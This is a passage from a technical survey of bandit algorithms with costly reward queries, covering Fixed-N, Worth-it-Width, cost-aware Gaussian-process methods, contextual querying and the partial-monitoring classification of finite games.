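In practice, the constant $C$ can lead to far too many queries. For their two-armed experiments, Tucker and colleagues used $C = 8\sqrt{K\log(KT/\delta)}$ with $\delta = 0.5$, which is about 37 for 10,000 rounds. At $c = 1$, Fixed-N then makes about 3,240 queries, compared with 292 when $C$ is 1. Picking one of the two arms blindly would lose 5,000 times the gap on average, so Fixed-N does worse than a blind choice unless the gap is above about 0.65. The guarantee is for very long horizons, and the share of rounds queried falls from about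 64% for 1,000 rounds to 16% for 100,000.

UCB may also be a poor way to allocate the queries. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, in some bandits, the less an algorithm loses while exploring, the larger the error in its final choice must be. UCB soon plays the worse arm only rarely, so it learns about that arm slowly. With 200 queries and two arms that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, querying each arm 100 times gives about a 0.2% chance of picking the wrong one. Querying the better arm 180 times and the worse one 20 times gives about a 4% chance. The uneven split loses 16 less reward during the queries, but over the next 9,800 rounds it loses about 82 on average, compared with about 4 for the even split.

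### The Worth-it-Width algorithm

Fixed-N makes the same number of queries however large the gap between the arms is. Tucker and colleagues' second algorithm, Worth-it-Width, uses the results to stop querying early when the arms are clearly different, or when they are too similar for the difference to matter.

They start with one unknown arm and one arm whose mean reward is known. After $n$ queries, the unknown arm's true mean is within $\sqrt{2\log(2T/\delta)/n}$ of its observed average, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run. The agent can therefore tell which arm is better after at most $8\log(2T/\delta)/\Delta^2$ queries. It pays $c$ for each of these, whereas committing to the wrong arm loses at most $T\Delta$. Finding out is certain to be worthwhile only if

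$$\frac{8c\log(2T/\delta)}{\Delta^2} \le T\Delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta \ge \left(\frac{8c\log(2T/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The quantity on the right is the width that gives the algorithm its name. Apart from the logarithm, it is the hardest gap from the earlier calculation. The agent doesn't know $\Delta$, so it uses the largest gap consistent with its observations. The agent stops querying when it knows which arm is better or when this largest gap is below the width.

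With several unknown arms, the agent computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for each arm. The arm with the highest lower bound is the safest one to commit to. The agent measures how far each arm's upper bound exceeds that lower bound, which is the most it could lose by choosing the safest arm instead. With $K$ arms the stopping width is

$$w = \left(\frac{8c\log(2KT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

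If the possible loss is at most $w$ for every arm other than the safest one, the agent commits to the safest arm. Otherwise it queries either the safest arm or the arm with the largest possible loss, whichever it has observed less often.

Tucker and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this algorithm has regret of order $Kc^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The fuller proof in their supplement allows for a reward loss of up to 1 in every query round. That loss is small next to the query cost only if $c$ is not far below 1, so the proof supports the cube-root dependence on $c$ only in that range.

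The table shows how the algorithm responds to the gap when there are two arms and 10,000 rounds, with $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. The width is then about 0.21. The figures assume that the observed averages equal the true means and that the queries are split evenly between the arms.

| Gap | Queries | Regret | Regret of a blind choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 500 |
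| 0.3 | 700 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 360 | 450 | 2,500 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 250 | 4,000 |

Worth-it-Width makes only a fraction of Fixed-N's queries when the gap is large, but it makes thousands of pointless queries when the arms are nearly identical, because its wide confidence intervals take many observations to shrink below $w$. In this setting, it does better than a blind choice only when the gap is above about 0.22.

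### Tests with two arms

Tucker and colleagues tested both algorithms on two arms with success rates of $0.5 + \Delta/2$ and $0.5 - \Delta/2$. In the main experiments, they used $c = 1$, horizons of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, and 20 trials for each setting. They compared the algorithms with a version of UCB that queries in every round and with MCCH, the mind-changing cost heuristic described earlier. They also tested Delta Max Regret, which queries when one more observation would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than $c$.

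When each query costs 1, querying in every round costs $T$ in total. This is at least as much as the loss from always playing the worse arm, because that loss is $T\Delta$, which can't be more than $T$.

Fixed-N had almost the same regret whatever the gap, with little variation between trials. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width throughout, and much better when the gap was small. MCCH did better than Delta Max Regret with small gaps and short horizons, but worse with larger gaps and longer horizons.

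The difference comes from MCCH's tendency to commit sooner, and more often to the wrong arm. Suppose that 500 extra queries would raise an agent's chance of choosing correctly from 80% to 95%, and that the gap is 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds, this improvement reduces regret by at most 15, while at $c = 1$ the queries cost 500. Over 100,000 rounds, it reduces regret by about 1,500, so the extra queries are worthwhile. Committing early is therefore sensible on a short run, even though the choice is often wrong.

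In the supplement, Tucker and colleagues varied the price $c$ from 0.01 to 100. Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width outperformed MCCH when $c$ was 1 or less, and MCCH did better at higher prices. Cautious confidence intervals require many queries, which add less to regret when $c$ is low. MCCH's constant $\alpha$ came from experiments at prices of 2 and 50, so it may have suited high prices better than low ones.

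Tucker and colleagues also tested which parts of Worth-it-Width mattered by removing them. A simple version played UCB and queried until one arm's lower bound was above the other's upper bound. It did about as badly as querying in every round, because UCB played the worse arm too rarely to bring its upper bound down, so the intervals kept overlapping and the agent kept querying.

A second version divided its queries more evenly, as Worth-it-Width does, but had no stopping width. With $c = 100$ and 10,000 rounds, it matched the full algorithm when the gap between arms was large but did much worse when the gap was small, because it kept querying to separate arms that hardly differed. In further tests in the supplement, the full algorithm's advantage over a simpler version appeared at small gaps once $c$ reached 10.

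Schur and colleagues later compared their own algorithms with Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width, using 30 runs per setting and typically 50 arms and 2,000 rounds. With a uniform price of 1, their algorithms had lower regret than both at every horizon they tested. Fixed-N's regret also grew faster with the horizon than the others' did, which Schur and colleagues attribute to its fixed number of queries. Similar arms had similar rewards in these tests, so one query could reveal something about several arms. Worth-it-Width ignores this similarity, which puts it at a disadvantage when there are many arms. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the methods would rank on independent arms, the case for which Tucker and colleagues designed Worth-it-Width.

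## Unequal prices, related actions and changing contexts

The bandit results so far mostly assume that every query has the same price and that observing one arm reveals nothing about the others. Both assumptions often fail in human review. For example, a long proof costs more to check than a short fact. In online advertising, as Schur and colleagues point out, a randomized trial costs more with a narrow, premium audience than with a broad one. Similar actions also tend to have similar rewards. An advert that works on 30-year-olds will probably work on 35-year-olds, so an agent can learn about an expensive audience by testing a similar, cheaper one.

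### When a cheap observation replaces an expensive one

Schur and colleagues model related actions with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown mean rewards of all actions as jointly normal. The kernel function gives the prior covariance between the mean rewards of any two actions. After each query, the agent updates its estimate $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\text{sd}(x)$ for every action $x$, including actions it has never played.

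Suppose a query costs 1 for one action and 91 for another. Both mean rewards have a prior variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and each observation has noise of variance 1. Ten queries of the first action cost 10 and lower the variance for the second action from 1 to about 0.26. Matching this with direct queries of the second action would take three, which cost 273. But no number of queries of the first action can lower the variance for the second below $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so an agent that needs more precision has to query the second action directly.

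To bound regret in such problems, Schur and colleagues start from the maximum information gain $\gamma_T(S)$, the most that $T$ noisy observations of actions in a set $S$ can reveal about their rewards:

$$\gamma_T(S) = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T \in S} \tfrac12 \log\det\left(I + K/\sigma^2\right).$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of prior covariances between the observed actions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The gain is small when the actions in $S$ are closely related. The cost-adjusted information gain brings in the prices $c(x)$:

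$$\Gamma_T(c) = \int_0^{c_{\max}} \gamma_T\big(\{x : c(x) \ge v\}\big)\, dv.$$

At each price level $v$, the formula measures how much there is to learn about the actions that cost at least $v$. The total is large only if there is a lot to learn about expensive actions. When every action has the same price $c$, the total is $c\,\gamma_T$.

For independent arms, $\gamma_T(S)$ is at most the number of arms in $S$ times $\tfrac12\log(1+T/\sigma^2)$. Each arm contributes to the integral at every price level up to its own price, so $\Gamma_T(c)$ is at most the sum of the prices times the same factor.

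Suppose there are ten independent arms, nine priced at 1 and one at 91. The integral counts all ten arms between price levels 0 and 1, which adds 10, and only the expensive arm between 1 and 91, which adds 90, for a total of 100. Schur and colleagues' algorithm, C3-GP, has regret of order $\Gamma_T(c)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so the factor on $T^{2/3}$ is $100^{1/3} \approx 4.6$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

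The sum of prices appears because the agent needs about $1/w^2$ queries of each arm to detect differences of size $w$. Those queries cost about the sum of the prices divided by $w^2$, while leaving such differences undetected loses up to $Tw$ in reward. Choosing $w$ to balance the two gives the cube root.

Schur and colleagues compare this with a bound for earlier algorithms that grows as $c_{\max}^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, a factor of about 20.9 in the example. As noted earlier, the exponent on $K$ may be too high. With the $K^{1/3}$ of Fixed-N, charging every arm the highest price gives $910^{1/3} \approx 9.7$, and using each arm's own price roughly halves that bound.

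In the contextual model of Baudry and colleagues, the average price can likewise replace the single price $c$, and $K$ times the average is again the sum of the prices. Reyzin, Saha and Wu (2026), in *Expert Advice with Costly Observations*, study experts with different prices, but their bound uses only an upper limit on all the prices, so it is the same whether one expert is expensive or ten are.

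For independent arms, Schur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on $\Gamma_T(c)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ by more than constant and logarithmic factors. If one arm accounts for at least a quarter of the total price, as the arm priced at 91 does, the proof reuses the earlier two-bandit argument with that arm as the uncertain one.

### Two algorithms for unequal prices

C3-GP gives each action $x$ an upper bound $u(x) = \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta_T}\,\text{sd}(x)$ and a lower bound $\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \sqrt{\beta_T}\,\text{sd}(x)$, where $\beta_T$ sets how wide the bounds are. It then takes these steps.

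1. **Burn-in.** The agent queries whichever action has the largest $\text{sd}(x)$, for at most $T^{4/7}$ rounds, or 77 rounds when $T = 2{,}000$. It stops sooner if the largest standard deviation times $\gamma_T$ falls to $\Gamma_T(c)$ or below.
2. **Incumbent.** The agent finds the action with the highest lower bound, which is the safest one to commit to.
3. **Challenger.** For every other action, it computes the most by which that action could beat the incumbent, $u(x) - \ell(\text{incumbent})$, and multiplies this by a price factor
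$$\sqrt{\frac{a(x) + c(x)}{g(x) + c(x)}}.$$
Here $g(x)$ is the most reward that playing $x$ could lose, and $a(x)$ is $2\sqrt{\beta_T}$ times the sum of the standard deviations of $x$ and of the action with the highest upper bound. The action with the highest score is the challenger.
4. **Stopping.** If the challenger's score is below a threshold $\lambda$, the agent plays the incumbent for the remaining rounds without querying.
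5. **Querying.** Otherwise it queries the challenger or the incumbent, whichever has the wider confidence interval after applying the same price factor.

For any action that could plausibly be the best, the price factor is at least 1 and falls towards 1 as the price rises. Suppose two candidates and the action with the highest upper bound all have the same estimate, with intervals extending 0.3 either side of it. Then $a = 1.2$ and $g = 0.6$. The factor is 1.17 for a candidate priced at 1 and 1.003 for one priced at 91, so the agent prefers the cheap one. The price therefore decides between similar candidates but doesn't exclude an expensive one. Most of the saving has to come from related actions, because cheap queries narrow the intervals of expensive related actions until those actions can no longer plausibly be the best.

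The threshold $\lambda$ is proportional to $(\Gamma_T(c)/T)^{1/3}$, apart from the burn-in term and factors such as $\beta_T$. Since the factor for the best action is at least 1, a score below $\lambda$ means the incumbent is at most $\lambda$ worse than the best action, so committing to it loses at most $T\lambda$. The burn-in ignores prices, so it could be expensive, but for independent arms it ends once the largest standard deviation is below the average price. In the ten-arm example, where the average price is 10, there would be no burn-in if the prior standard deviation were 1.

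The second algorithm, GP-C-LUCB, is simpler. Its challenger is the action with the highest upper bound among those other than the incumbent, and the agent queries whichever of the two has the larger standard deviation. It stops querying when the challenger's upper bound exceeds the incumbent's lower bound by at most $v = (8\,\Gamma_T(c)\,\beta_T\sigma^2/T)^{1/3}$. Prices affect only this threshold, so the agent may keep querying an expensive action when querying a cheaper neighbour would give nearly as much information.

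### Logarithmic regret on a fixed problem

Schur and colleagues designed GP-C-LUCB for problems with clear gaps. If the horizon is long enough that $v$ is below the smallest gap, the agent stops only after it has found the best arm, as long as its confidence intervals are valid. Its regret then comes entirely from the query rounds. For independent arms, each arm that isn't the best contributes an amount proportional to

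$$\frac{\Delta + c}{\Delta^2},$$

and the best arm contributes $c/\Delta_{\min}^2$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. The agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ queries to rule out an arm with gap $\Delta$, and each costs $c$ plus the lost reward $\Delta$. With $c = 1$, an arm with a gap of 0.1 contributes 110, and one with a gap of 0.5 contributes 6.

If all the gaps in the ten-arm example are 0.1, the contributions add up to 10,090, and the expensive arm accounts for about 9,100 of that. If the expensive arm has a gap of 0.5 instead, it contributes only 366 and the total falls to 1,346. A high price matters much less when a few observations are enough to rule the arm out.

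These contributions are multiplied by logarithms of $T$. If the agent picks the wrong arm, it loses up to $T\Delta$, so it must reduce the chance of a mistake roughly in proportion to $1/T$. After $n$ queries, that chance falls exponentially with $n\Delta^2$, so the agent needs about $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ queries. The worst case still grows as $T^{2/3}$, because the hardest gap shrinks as the horizon grows.

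The table compares the two rates for $c = 1$ and a fixed gap of 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Horizon | $c\log T/\Delta^2$ | $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 921 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,382 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,842 | 215,443 |

With 10,000 rounds, the agent does better by committing before it is sure. The logarithmic rate helps only at longer horizons. For two independent arms with this gap, unit prices and noise of variance 1, the guarantee for GP-C-LUCB applies only from about 85,000 rounds, even with $\beta_T = 1$, and cautious intervals need a larger $\beta_T$.

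### Experiments with unequal prices

The synthetic tests described earlier used equal prices. When Schur and colleagues instead drew each arm's price at random, C3-GP and GP-C-LUCB still had lower regret than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width at every horizon. Adding arms raised the regret of Worth-it-Width quickly but that of C3-GP and GP-C-LUCB only slightly, because the arms lie at random points in a fixed square and so are closer together when there are more of them.

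Schur and colleagues then raised the highest price while keeping the other prices low, in one setting for a single arm and in the other for a whole region. C3-GP's regret stayed almost flat in both settings, while the regret of the competing methods rose.

Two features of these tests favour C3-GP. Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width accept only one price, so Schur and colleagues ran them with the highest price of any arm. The setting with an expensive region also follows a theoretical example in which observing that region teaches an agent almost nothing. With 2,000 rounds, a price of 40 and noise of variance 1, each expensive action in that example has a prior standard deviation of about 0.0035. The example's cost-adjusted information gain is at most 0.85 however high the price, but an agent could tell that those queries are pointless without observing cheaper neighbouring actions.

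They also tried playing the action with the highest ratio of upper bound to price and querying in every round. This method's regret was so large that they left it out of the main graphs. An action's price matters only when the agent queries, so the method loses reward by playing low-priced actions in rounds when it doesn't need to query.

Schur and colleagues tested the algorithms on real data from a power plant. They reduced four measured features to two dimensions, divided the space into 16 bins and treated each bin as an arm whose reward was the plant's hourly electrical output. Both new algorithms beat the older ones at every horizon. C3-GP did best, which they attribute to the lower cost of querying neighbouring bins.

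The prices in this test were random numbers between 1 and 5, unrelated to the bins' positions, so an expensive bin often had a cheap neighbour. This is probably less common in human review, where the tasks most similar to a long proof are other long proofs, which are also expensive to check.

### What is unproved for related actions

The upper bound for C3-GP holds for any kernel with bounded variance, given the algorithm's other conditions. The matching lower bound covers only independent arms and actions that fall into unrelated groups, each with a single price. Schur and colleagues leave open whether $\Gamma_T(c)$ is the right measure for general kernels. Settling this would require a bound on how much cheap observations can reveal about rewards that are expensive to observe.

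The formula does not account for such inference. Suppose two actions cost 1 and 91 to observe, and their mean rewards are always negatives of each other. An agent can learn both means by observing only the cheaper action, so its regret should scale with a price of 1. But the expensive action contributes to $\Gamma_T(c)$ at every price level up to 91, which makes the bound about 4.5 times too large. Schur and colleagues conjecture that cases like this are limited when prices vary smoothly, because actions similar enough to be informative about each other would then have similar prices.

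### Querying when contexts change

The two-phase result no longer applies when the agent sees a context before acting, because an unfamiliar context may appear late in the run. For an agent with a query budget, Efroni and colleagues propose querying only when the confidence interval is wider than one over the square root of the available budget. Ignoring constants, the threshold is 0.05 with 400 queries available and 0.01 with 10,000. The agent then makes fewer queries in familiar contexts and keeps more for unfamiliar ones. They show that this performs well even when an adversary influences the contexts.

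For a price instead of a budget, Tucker and colleagues propose Delta Max Regret. Let $\Phi(O_t)$ be an upper bound on the regret per round, given the observations $O_t$ so far, and let $o_t$ be the observation on offer. The agent queries when

$$(T-t)\left[\Phi(O_t) - \Phi(O_t \cup \{o_t\})\right] \ge c.$$

The left-hand side is the fall in possible regret over the remaining rounds. With $\Phi = C/\sqrt n$ after $n$ queries, the rule reproduces Fixed-N. Like the one-step value of information, it looks only one query ahead. But an observation can narrow a confidence bound even when no single result could change the agent's choice, so the rule doesn't stop after one lucky success. It is a heuristic, and Tucker and colleagues don't prove a bound on its regret.

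With two arms, $\Phi$ can be the largest possible loss that Worth-it-Width tracks. In the earlier example with identical arms, 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, the agent would then stop after about 1,500 queries instead of 4,200. This is consistent with Worth-it-Width's large advantage in the two-armed experiments when the gap between the arms was small. On very short runs, such as the 40-round test by Tucker and colleagues, its cautious bounds made it query too often.

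### Delta Max Regret with LinUCB

The contextual version builds on LinUCB, a standard algorithm for rewards that depend linearly on known features. In each round, the agent sees a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers for each arm. The average reward is the product of $x$ with an unknown vector of weights, which is the same in every round. A matrix $\Sigma$ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by $xx^\top$ with each queried $x$. The agent's uncertainty about the reward of $x$ is then

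$$\text{width}(x) = \sqrt{\beta\, x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}.$$

The agent plays the arm with the highest estimate plus width, and if the confidence region is valid, its regret in that round is at most twice that arm's width. Because the agent doesn't know future contexts, it sets $\Phi$ to the largest width that any permitted vector could have, which is the width in the direction it has explored least.

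Suppose $d = 2$, $\beta = 1$, vectors have length 1, and $\Sigma$ has 100 and 25 on its diagonal. The widths in the two directions are 0.1 and 0.2, so $\Phi = 0.2$. Observing the well-explored direction leaves $\Phi$ unchanged, so the agent doesn't query there. Observing the other direction lowers $\Phi$ to about 0.196. This reduction is worth about 39 over 10,000 remaining rounds, so the agent queries if $c$ is below about 39.

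The rule treats the worst direction as if it came up in every remaining round. If only one patient in a thousand has that feature, the rule overstates the value of learning about it by a large factor.

The published rule also prevents an agent from ever making its first query when $d$ is 2 or more. $\Sigma$ is the same in every direction at first, and one observation narrows it in only one direction, so the largest width doesn't fall. The agent did query in the experiments, so the implementation must have differed from the published rule.

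### Synthetic contexts and Yahoo! Front Page

In the synthetic tests, the agent chose among five arms for 10,000 rounds, with random feature vectors of length 1. Tucker and colleagues compared Delta Max Regret with Fixed-N and with a LinUCB agent that queried in every round, at query prices of 1 and 10. Noisier rewards led to more queries, but Delta Max Regret did not query in every round even when the noise had variance 10 and the average rewards lay between −1 and 1.

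It kept its advantage over Fixed-N with 5, 50 and 100 features. Both methods had lower regret with more features, probably because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, which makes the arms' rewards more alike. Fixed-N was a weak baseline here, since with five features, a price of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the constant Tucker and colleagues gave it makes it query in all 10,000 rounds.

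The real data came from an experiment in which Yahoo! placed articles on its front page at random. This let Tucker and colleagues simulate any policy without bias by keeping only the records where the policy's choice matched the article shown. Each arm was one of 20 articles, described by 35 numbers: 5 for the article, 5 for the user and 25 for the products of each article number and each user number. The simulations ran for 1,000 rounds at prices of 0.01 and 0.1.

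Delta Max Regret earned about as much per round as a linear regression model trained on all the data with free labels. Fixed-N improved over time but requested more labels than it needed. Doubling a guessed horizon did not hurt performance.

This is the best evidence that choosing which contexts to query saves labels, though the price was artificial, since a website records its users' clicks anyway. The regression model also shows only what a linear model can achieve, and the test doesn't cover rewards that depend on the context in more complicated ways.

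### Guarantees with contexts

Baudry and colleagues prove regret bounds with contexts for an agent that can observe any arm at a cost and knows how often each context occurs. When rewards don't change over time and each context has a single best arm, regret grows roughly as $(cKd/\Delta^2)\log T$. Their algorithm with this dependence on $T$ has a bound that can also grow with the inverse square of the rarest context's probability, so a context that appears in 1% of rounds can make the bound 10,000 times larger. A second algorithm avoids this factor but replaces $\log T$ with $\log^3 T$, which is about 85 times larger at 10,000 rounds.

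*The Cost of Information* studies an agent that gets some observations free. Below a critical number, free observations lower the total cost but not the rate at which regret grows. The earlier calculation for bandits without contexts makes this plausible. With 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, the best plan makes 292 queries for a total regret of 877. If 100 queries are free, the best plan still makes 292, and total regret falls by only 100. If 5,000 are free, the agent can use them all, which reduces its lost reward to about 141.

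## Partial monitoring: how feedback determines the rate of learning

In partial monitoring, the general family of games mentioned earlier, how fast an agent can learn depends on which actions return useful signals and whether those actions can ever be the best choice. This is why a cost for observing rewards raises a bandit agent's worst-case regret from order $\sqrt T$ to order $T^{2/3}$.

### A loss table and a signal table

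A finite partial monitoring game consists of two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. The loss table gives the loss (the negative of the reward) for each action under each outcome, and the signal table gives what the agent sees. The agent knows both tables from the start. In each round it picks an action, an outcome occurs, and the agent sees only the matching entry of the signal table. In the hardest version of the game, an adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes in advance.

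*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses a simplified spam filter as an example. For each email, the agent can guess "spam", guess "legitimate" or say that it doesn't know. A wrong guess loses 1. Saying "don't know" loses $c$ and reveals whether the email was spam, so it amounts to asking the user.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Signal if spam | Signal if legitimate |
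|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "spam" | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Guess "legitimate" | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
| Ask | $c$ | $c$ | "spam" | "legitimate" |

An agent that always guesses never finds out how many of its guesses were wrong.

### Cells and neighbouring actions

Let $p$ be the share of emails that are legitimate. Guessing "spam" loses $p$ per email on average, guessing "legitimate" loses $1-p$, and asking loses $c$. The cell of an action is the set of values of $p$ at which no other action has a lower average loss.

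The possible values of $p$ form a line from 0 to 1, which divides into cells according to which action is best. If $c = 0.2$, guessing "spam" is best from 0 to 0.2, asking is best from 0.2 to 0.8, and guessing "legitimate" is best from 0.8 to 1. If $c = 0.6$, the two guesses have cells that meet at 0.5, and asking has none, because the better guess loses at most 0.5 per email on average, which is less than $c$. An action with no cell, such as asking here, is called dominated.

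Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border. On the line, a border is a single point. With three possible outcomes, the frequencies fill a triangle, which the cells divide up. Neighbours must then share an edge, not just a corner.

At $c = 0.6$, the two guesses are neighbours. At $c = 0.2$, each guess is a neighbour of asking but not of the other guess.

### Global and local observability

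To find the best action, the agent has to work out which side of each border the true frequencies lie on. For each border, it needs to know only the difference in loss between the two neighbouring actions, not the loss of either one.

A game is globally observable if the agent can estimate this difference for every pair of neighbours using the signals of some actions, however bad those actions are. Write $\ell_{a,o}$ for the loss from action $a$ under outcome $o$, and $\Phi_{k,o}$ for the signal that action $k$ returns. For neighbours $a$ and $b$, there must be a function $v$ that assigns a number to each action and signal so that

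$$\sum_{k} v(k, \Phi_{k,o}) = \ell_{a,o} - \ell_{b,o} \quad \text{for every outcome } o.$$

The agent can then estimate the difference by averaging these numbers over its observations, after correcting for how often it plays each action.

Local observability requires the same thing, but the function $v$ may use signals only from the two neighbours and any other action that is optimal everywhere on their shared border. If there is no such action, the agent must be able to compare the two neighbours from their own signals, which is how *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) describes the condition.

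In the spam game at $c = 0.6$, the agent can compare the two guesses by asking the user and counting $-1$ for each "spam" answer and $+1$ for each "legitimate" answer. The average tends to $2p - 1$, which is the loss from guessing "spam" minus the loss from guessing "legitimate", so the game is globally observable. It isn't locally observable, because guessing gives no feedback and asking is not optimal where the two guesses have equal loss.

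At $c = 0.2$, the agent has to compare guessing "spam" with asking. Each time it asks, it can count $-0.2$ if the answer is "spam" and $0.8$ if it is "legitimate". These values average to $p - 0.2$, the difference in expected loss between the two actions. This estimate uses only signals from asking, which is one of the two neighbouring actions being compared. The same method works for comparing asking with guessing "legitimate", so the game is locally observable.

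### The classification theorem

The classification theorem states that every finite game belongs to one of four classes, according to how its minimax regret grows with the horizon.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is at least as good as any other under every outcome | 0 | Spam game with $c = 0$ |
| Easy | Locally observable, with at least one pair of neighbours | $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms | Ordinary bandits, apple tasting, spam game with $0 < c \le 1/2$ |
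| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | Spam game with $c > 1/2$, active bandits with any $c > 0$ |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | $T$ | Two guesses and no way to ask |

The spam game without its third row is an example of a hopeless game. Suppose the emails are either all spam or all legitimate. The agent sees only blanks, so on average it guesses "spam" equally often in both cases. Its expected losses in the two cases add up to $T$, while always guessing correctly would lose nothing, so its regret is at least $T/2$ in one of them.

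In an ordinary bandit, each arm's signal is its own reward. The agent can compare any two arms by playing them, so the game is easy. In apple tasting, an orchard either sells or tastes each apple. Selling a rotten apple gives a loss of 1, and so does tasting a healthy one, because a tasted apple can't be sold. Only tasting shows whether an apple is rotten. The game is still easy because tasting is the best action whenever more than half the apples are rotten.

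Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* that apple tasting has the same structure as a bandit with one known arm and one unknown arm. Subtracting 1 from both actions' losses when the apple is rotten doesn't change the difference between them. Selling then always has a loss of 0, like a known arm, and tasting is the unknown arm, whose loss the agent sees.

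### Who proved what

Rustichini introduced partial monitoring in 1999, using a slightly different definition of regret. In 2001 Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved that no algorithm can achieve sublinear worst-case regret in games without global observability, and gave an algorithm whose regret in all other games is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors improved this to $T^{2/3}$ and showed that no algorithm could achieve a better rate on one game, a spam filter in which requesting a label incurs a loss of 1. They also asked which games allow faster learning.

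Antos and colleagues worked out how feedback determines the rate of learning for almost all games with two outcomes. In 2011, Bartók and co-authors extended the result to any finite number of outcomes drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and showed that local observability separates easy games from hard ones. They conjectured that this also holds when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Foster and Rakhlin then designed NeighborhoodWatch, an algorithm that achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate on easy games against an adversary. By 2014, Bartók and co-authors had an almost complete classification, including the lower bound for hard games.

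The missing case was games with degenerate actions, which are sometimes optimal but only where another action is equally good. Asking is degenerate at $c = 1/2$, where its cell is the single point $p = 1/2$. The signals from a degenerate action can still make a hard game easy. Earlier work had solved these games for random outcomes but not for outcomes chosen by an adversary.

Lattimore and Szepesvári closed the gap with a new algorithm, NeighborhoodWatch2, and corrected errors in the earlier proofs. Exploring degenerate actions at a fixed rate is not enough for $\sqrt T$ regret. Their algorithm instead uses the fact that a degenerate action's loss is a mixture of the losses of two neighbours. At $c = 1/2$, asking has the same expected loss as guessing "spam" half the time and "legitimate" half the time. The algorithm can therefore move equal amounts of probability from the two guesses to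 asking without raising its expected loss.

Their follow-up paper, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, removed the logarithm of $T$ from the bound for easy games without degenerate actions. It also removed constants that could be arbitrarily large even when the numbers of actions and outcomes were fixed. The proof showed only that a suitable algorithm exists, and a later paper of theirs gave an efficient one.

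### Why the rate changes at one half

The change from easy to hard at $c = 1/2$ follows from what the agent gives up when it asks. Suppose $p$ is either $1/2 - \varepsilon$ or $1/2 + \varepsilon$, and the agent doesn't know which. The better guess loses $1/2 - \varepsilon$ on average, so each time the agent asks, it adds

$$c - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$$

to its regret.

At $c = 1/2$, this is $\varepsilon$, so a question adds less to regret when the two guesses are closer, just as playing the worse arm does in an ordinary bandit when the arms are closer. Regret is therefore of order $\sqrt T$. At $c = 0.6$, each question adds at least 0.1 to regret, however close the guesses are. This 0.1 acts like the query cost in an active bandit, so regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

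When $c$ is below 1/2, the difficult frequencies are different. At $c = 0.2$, for example, asking and guessing "spam" are almost equally good when $p$ is near 0.2. Asking is then at most slightly worse than guessing, and it is better if $p$ is just above 0.2. When $p$ is near 1/2, asking is clearly the best action, so the agent gets information by acting optimally.

The threshold of one half depends on the two errors being equally bad. Antos and colleagues give a simple test for games with two outcomes. It plots each action as a point, with its loss under one outcome on the horizontal axis and its loss under the other on the vertical axis. The actions that can be best lie along the lower-left edge of the plot. Apart from degenerate cases, a game that is neither trivial nor hopeless is easy unless two consecutive actions on this edge both return blank signals.

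In the spam game, the guesses are at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and asking is at $(c,c)$, which falls below the line between them when $c < 1/2$. If blocking a legitimate email loses 10 instead of 1, the first guess moves to $(0,10)$ and the threshold rises to $10/11$, or about 0.91. More serious errors therefore make asking worthwhile at larger values of $c$.

### Asking for a decision and asking for a grade

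In the spam game, the agent can let the user decide what to do with an email instead of guessing, which is often called deferral. The agent then loses $c$ but can't be wrong. In an active bandit, a query reveals the reward only after the agent has acted, so it doesn't improve that action.

Krueger and colleagues describe an active bandit with $K$ arms as a partial monitoring game with $2K$ actions, one with a query and one without for each arm. With two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, the game has four outcomes, one for each pair of rewards. Playing an arm with a query always loses exactly $c$ more than playing it without one, so when $c > 0$ the queried actions are dominated and the only neighbours are the two unqueried actions. These give no feedback, so the game is not locally observable. It is still globally observable, because the agent can compare the arms by querying both, and it is therefore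 a hard game for every $c > 0$.

At $c = 0$, the queried and unqueried versions of an arm have identical losses. Local observability allows the agent to use the signals of such duplicates, so the game becomes easy. This is expected, because the game is then an ordinary bandit.

Suppose the spam game changes from deferral to grading, so that the agent must always guess but can have the user check the guess afterwards at cost $c$. Guessing "spam" with a check loses $c$ if the email is spam and $1+c$ if it is legitimate, which is $c$ more than the unchecked guess loses in either case. At $c = 0.2$, the game with grading is hard, while the game with deferral is easy.

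The two versions also differ in how low a loss the agent can reach and how often it asks. Suppose that 60% of 10,000 emails are spam and $c = 0.2$. An agent that defers every email loses 2,000. An agent that can only request grades loses at least 4,000, because even the better guess is wrong 40% of the time. The best deferring agent asks the user 10,000 times, whereas the earlier rough formula for active bandits gives about 855 queries. The easy game has lower regret, but it can take far more of the user's time because the agent never has a reason to stop asking.

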